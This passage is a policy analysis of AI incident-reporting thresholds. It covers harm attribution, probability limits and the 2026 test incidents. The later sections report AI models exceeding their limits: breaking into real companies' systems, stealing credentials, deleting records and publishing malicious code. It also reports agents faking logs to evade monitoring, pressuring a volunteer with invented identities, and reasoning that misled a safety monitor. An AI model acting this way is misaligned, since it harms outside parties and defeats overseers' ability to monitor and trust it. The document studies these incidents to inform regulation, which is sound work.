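An attributable fraction also doesn't measure how much harm a model added, so a numerical test should subtract the baseline and compare the added dollars or deaths with the threshold. A model that adds 20 percent to losses, bringing them to $10 billion, has an attributable fraction of about 17 percent and has done roughly $1.7 billion of extra damage. A model with a fraction of 90 percent in losses of $1.1 billion has done less than $1 billion. A 50 percent rule would cover only the second model, even though it did less damage.

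Even then the baseline can shift with each release. Suppose criminals cause $500 million of losses a year without AI. One model raises the figure to $1.4 billion, a later one to $2.2 billion, and a third to $3 billion. If the law compares each model with the world just before its release, none of them has added $1 billion, although losses have risen by $2.5 billion. Fixing the baseline at a world without foundation models avoids this, but losses in that world get harder to estimate every year, and eventually any estimate would be mostly guesswork.

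Whether to count the whole harm or only the part the model added should probably depend on what the law uses the total for. Reports exist so that officials can find out what happened, and officials need to know about a $1.4 billion crime wave whether the model caused 90 percent of it or 30 percent. The phrase "materially contribute" is broad enough to cover both cases, and the law could pair it with Europe's "reasonable likelihood" so that developers don't wait for proof before reporting. Compensation is easier to divide, as the asbestos case showed, and having a developer pay a share of the damages would be fairer to it than all or nothing.

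The harm a model would add matters most when the government is deciding whether to block its release, as Anthropic's draft bill would allow, because a ban does little good if criminals already have an equally capable model. But a court that accepted this argument from one developer would have to accept it from the next, so the government could block only the first model to reach each new level of danger. A regulator could avoid this by judging all models at the same level of danger together, which is fairer but would mean acting against several companies at once.

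## Estimating harm before and after the event

The last section treated the gangs' losses as known. In practice, a developer with a report due in 72 hours has only a rough idea of the damage, and one deciding whether to release a model has to guess about attacks that haven't happened. Estimates of past losses improve as victims add up their losses, but a forecast of a rare catastrophe may not improve for years because few events exist to check it against.

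### Day three of an attack

Suppose Gang A launches one large attack instead of 18 smaller ones. It sets the model to spread destructive software on its own, and the software reaches several hundred companies within a day, so all the damage comes from a single incident. On the third day, many victims are still offline and some haven't noticed the attack. The developer's analysts estimate the damage at about $400 million but know it could be much higher.

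Losses like these are lopsided, since the damage can't fall below zero but can turn out to be many times the first guess. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Suppose the middle estimate is $400 million and the standard deviation of the logarithm, which measures the spread, is 1. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the true loss lies between $150 million and $1.1 billion. The chance that it exceeds $1 billion is:

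1 − Φ(ln(1,000 ÷ 400) ÷ 1) = 1 − Φ(0.92) ≈ 18 percent

Φ(0.92) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point 0.92 standard deviations above the middle. The true loss has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, which is $400 million × e^1.645, or about $2.1 billion.

A developer that uses its middle estimate of $400 million doesn't report this attack, because that is well below the $1 billion threshold. Given the same evidence, a developer that has to use the 95th percentile does report it. The first developer reports once the chance of passing $1 billion reaches 50 percent, and the second once it reaches 5 percent.

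The right probability threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. At 18 percent, reporting makes sense if a missed report would do more than about 4.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary one (0.82 ÷ 0.18). An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, while a missed one could leave officials unaware of an attack that is still spreading, so a low threshold seems right for reporting. A mistaken ban on the model could cost the company billions of dollars, so an 18 percent chance would be weak grounds for one.

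An upper-bound rule covers fewer cases as the evidence improves, as with the 99 percent bound for nuclear weapons workers. Suppose that by day ten the middle estimate is still $400 million but the spread has halved. The chance of passing $1 billion is then about 3 percent, and the 95th percentile is $910 million, so the developer would no longer have to report. A developer could therefore benefit from waiting, unless the deadline runs from its first estimate.

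### Reasonable belief and later corrections

The "reasonable belief" that starts the deadline in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act works well for yes-or-no facts, such as whether somebody has copied a model's weights, but less well for a dollar total. One lawyer might think that an 18 percent chance of a loss above $1 billion falls far short of a reasonable belief that the loss exceeds that amount. Another might reply that the developer already knows about a huge attack and cannot reasonably rule out a catastrophe.

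California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. If the damage estimate rises from $400 million to $1.2 billion on day 20, the developer has arguably discovered a critical safety incident only then, and its report is due on day 35. The statute doesn't require the developer to make an estimate, so the deadline may never start for a company that doesn't add up the victims' losses.

Reporting in stages avoids much of this. The EU's cyber rules, for example, require a quick warning and better figures later. An AI law could require developers to report any large attack involving their model within days and give the damage as a range, such as $150 million to $1.1 billion. Officials would learn about the attack while they could still act, and developers would not have to give an exact total before they knew it.

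A staged system also needs compulsory corrections. Under the California law, as copied in AGORA, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but does not have to. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If developers don't correct their early figures, the summary will repeat them.

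### A size without a probability

Before an attack, the developer's main question is which dangers count as catastrophic risks. The statutes set the size of the harm but not its probability, and require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Suppose a developer's analysts identify two dangers in a new model:

- a 1-in-20 chance each year that somebody uses it in a gas attack that kills 100 people;
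- a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that somebody uses it to make a virus that kills 500,000 people.

The expected number of deaths is five a year in both cases. The analysts have foreseen both dangers, so whether they meet the definition depends on the meaning of "material". If it means reasonably likely, the gas attack qualifies and the virus may not. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), an American securities case about merger talks, the Supreme Court instead balanced an uncertain event's probability against its likely size. On that approach both dangers are equally material. An even chance each year of an attack that kills ten people also gives five expected deaths a year, but that attack is outside the definition because ten deaths is below the threshold.

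Some regulators would treat the virus as much worse than the gas attack. Under a long-standing Dutch guideline for accidents at chemical sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Other countries and industries use other limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. These industries have decades of accident records, so the disagreement is mostly about how much risk people should have to accept.

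A probability of harm also needs a time period, because a 1 percent risk each year adds up to nearly 10 percent over ten years. The statutes don't specify which figure a developer should consider. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per year of running a reactor. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies, but they point out that a terrorist group could take several years to develop a biological weapon, so a one-year period would miss that risk.

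Someone also has to decide whether to assess dangers separately or together. The US government used to set three separate risk limits for rocket launches, of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. It replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same in total. Without a rule of this kind, an AI developer could split a 5 percent risk of a catastrophic cyberattack into ten kinds of target, each with a risk of about half a percent, and call each one immaterial.

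This vagueness, like the uncertainty about victim numbers, matters little under the state disclosure laws but would be a serious problem in a law that could block a model.

### Weighing danger against benefit

The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would have to consider probability when they weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. But the U.S. House text gives no figures and no method for comparing the two.

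If the assessors used expected values in dollars, a model with a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to a $2 trillion disaster would have an expected loss of $20 billion a year. It would pass if its benefits were $30 billion a year and fail if they were $10 billion. The bill would allow more danger from a more useful model, with no upper limit. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk.

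The usual alternative is to set a ceiling first and weigh costs and benefits only below it. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A ceiling like this would prevent a model's popularity from justifying a very high risk, though someone would have to choose the figure.

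### Proposals for explicit probability limits

Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds, meaning limits on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a weapon. The FRONTIER Act uses "risk thresholds" for figures that a developer would set to judge a model's capabilities, which Koessler and colleagues would call capability thresholds.

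The paper recommends using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. If one group a year attempts an attack, with a 1 percent chance of success without AI, the model may raise that chance to at most 2 percent. The capability threshold is then the point at which a model's help doubles a beginner's chance of success, and developers can run trials to check whether a model reaches it.

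The calculation depends heavily on how many groups are trying. If five groups a year attempt an attack, the model can raise each one's chance only from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. In the 2025 laboratory trial described earlier, the estimated success rate with AI models was between 0.74 and 2.62 times the normal rate, a range too wide to show whether the models were below both limits or above both. The number of groups is also hard to estimate, because intelligence agencies have the best information on terrorists, while AI companies have the best information on their models.

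The main objection to risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept that current estimates are still highly unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI models fail. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If developers release 100 frontier models and none contributes to a catastrophe, the chance that any one release will do so could still be as high as about 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). It would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to show that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

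Other industries set limits that nobody could check by waiting for accidents. American aviation rules require that the failures most likely to bring down an aircraft happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers estimate such rates by testing parts and multiplying their failure rates. If a main system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and one failure doesn't make the other more likely, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. AI companies could try to estimate the risk of layered safeguards failing in the same way, but only if the layers fail independently.

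Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. One reply in the paper is to divide an attack into stages, such as getting hold of a virus and releasing it, and ask separate experts about each. That makes it harder for any expert to aim for a particular total, but small biases still compound when the estimates are multiplied. If five experts each lower their estimate by 20 percent, the combined estimate falls by about two thirds. Regulators would need to check the companies' figures or produce their own.

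The paper's broader reply is that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and a written limit makes that choice visible. It also stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result. For now, the paper recommends using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to settle them. That seems right, since *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a later attempt to base limits on expected harm, still had to rely on illustrative inputs. A rough estimate can help a company set its capability thresholds, but it would be a weak basis for a court order blocking a model.

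### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. At least three of the AI companies used exercises run by the same testing firm, Irregular, whose machines had internet access by mistake.

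Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real one, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

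In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed this account. It added a fourth break-in, from January, that the first review had missed, and disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on.

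| Organisation running or commissioning the test | What its models did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Access to live systems with stolen credentials |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | Data copied, records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw at one company | Disputed |
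| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Reportedly no information taken |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tried to get malicious code into public software | None found |

Google's Gemini model used simple methods in its three break-ins. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), it guessed passwords in one and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

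Nobody reported a death or injury in any of these cases, and no dollar figure for the damage seems to be public. The losses were almost certainly far below the statutory threshold of $1 billion. Even if the malicious package had cost $1 million to clean up on each of the 15 systems, the total would have been $15 million, or 1.5 percent of the threshold.

### Which reports the law required

None of the state laws clearly required a report, and only California's was in force. At a California hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

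At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained that the law left "gaping holes". According to a CalMatters transcript, she said a loss of control had to be likely to kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Her description isn't quite accurate, because one injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable under the statute. But nobody was injured here, so the result was the same.

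KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes safety evaluations. But the exclusion appears only in the clause about models that deceive their developer, and it covers only tests designed to provoke that deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills.

That clause might have applied to OpenAI. According to Mission Local, an independent report in late August, after the official had testified, found that about 700 of the company's AI agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had to report the faked logs if the agents made them to get around its monitoring and if this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done.

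The federal bill doesn't require an injury, so the question would be what counts as a loss of control. An OpenAI representative told the California hearing that the company considers factors including whether the model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. Anthropic could argue on those grounds that it never lost control, because its models were doing their assigned exercise and the internet connection was the testers' mistake. OpenAI would have a harder time making that argument, because its models got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

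The victims' own reporting duties would not have filled the gap, because the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact about its first three incidents hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### Reporting the event instead of the loss

The Meta case shows why a loss is a poor trigger for these incidents. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, records that no damage occurred. Another AI-written entry, OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), classes the same event as harm to property and a disruption of operations. Both entries report that the model got into another company's systems. Anthropic also changed its account of the harm between July and September, but the basic fact of the break-ins stayed the same.

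The amount of harm can also depend on luck. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent based on Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but it described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. A busier volunteer might have accepted the code, and the same behaviour by the agent might then have caused serious harm.

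Near misses also help in estimating probabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on them because catastrophes are too rare to provide enough. The break-ins have already yielded some data. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in one test, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The company is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

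It also found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. This undermines the kind of multiplication that aviation engineers use. If a model acts recklessly in 1 run out of 1,000 and a monitor misses 1 case in 100, multiplying gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unnoticed incident. But if the same bad reasoning misleads both the model and the monitor, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. A regulator that received reports only of disasters would be unlikely to learn in time that the two failures were linked.

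An event-based rule could require a report whenever a developer learns that its model has entered an outside system without permission, whatever the damage. The main triggers would then apply to the four companies as follows:

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people or $1 billion | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control with death or injury (state laws) | No | No | No | No |
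| Deceiving the developer (state laws and federal bill) | Possibly | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Loss of control without injury (federal bill) | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Entering an outside system without permission (in none of the texts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One worry is that companies would have to file too many reports. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Anthropic's searches suggest the number would be manageable. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four it had disclosed. A broader trigger, such as any attempt by a model to get around a restriction, could produce thousands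 of reports.

SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, had a version of an event-based trigger. Among other things, it would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways its user hadn't asked for and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Senator Wiener believes the bill would have covered the OpenAI incident. OpenAI might have disputed whether the incident increased that risk, which is another judgment about probability. There would be less to dispute if the trigger depended only on unauthorised entry.

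Companies disclosed these incidents without such a rule, but not always quickly. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had gone public. In late July, Irregular told the affected companies about its testing mistakes. Google confirmed its three break-ins on September 18, after a newspaper reported them. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal disclosure duties before something more serious happens.

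A reporting duty could make companies less willing to search for problems, since a developer that doesn't read its transcripts has nothing to report. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later, and only because it was gathering transcripts for outside investigators. A law could require developers to check every test in which a model could have reached the internet, and penalise a failure to check more heavily than a late discovery. The check should also cover less powerful models. An Anthropic employee told the California hearing that one of the models in its incidents was not a frontier model, and the state encourages but does not require reports about such models.
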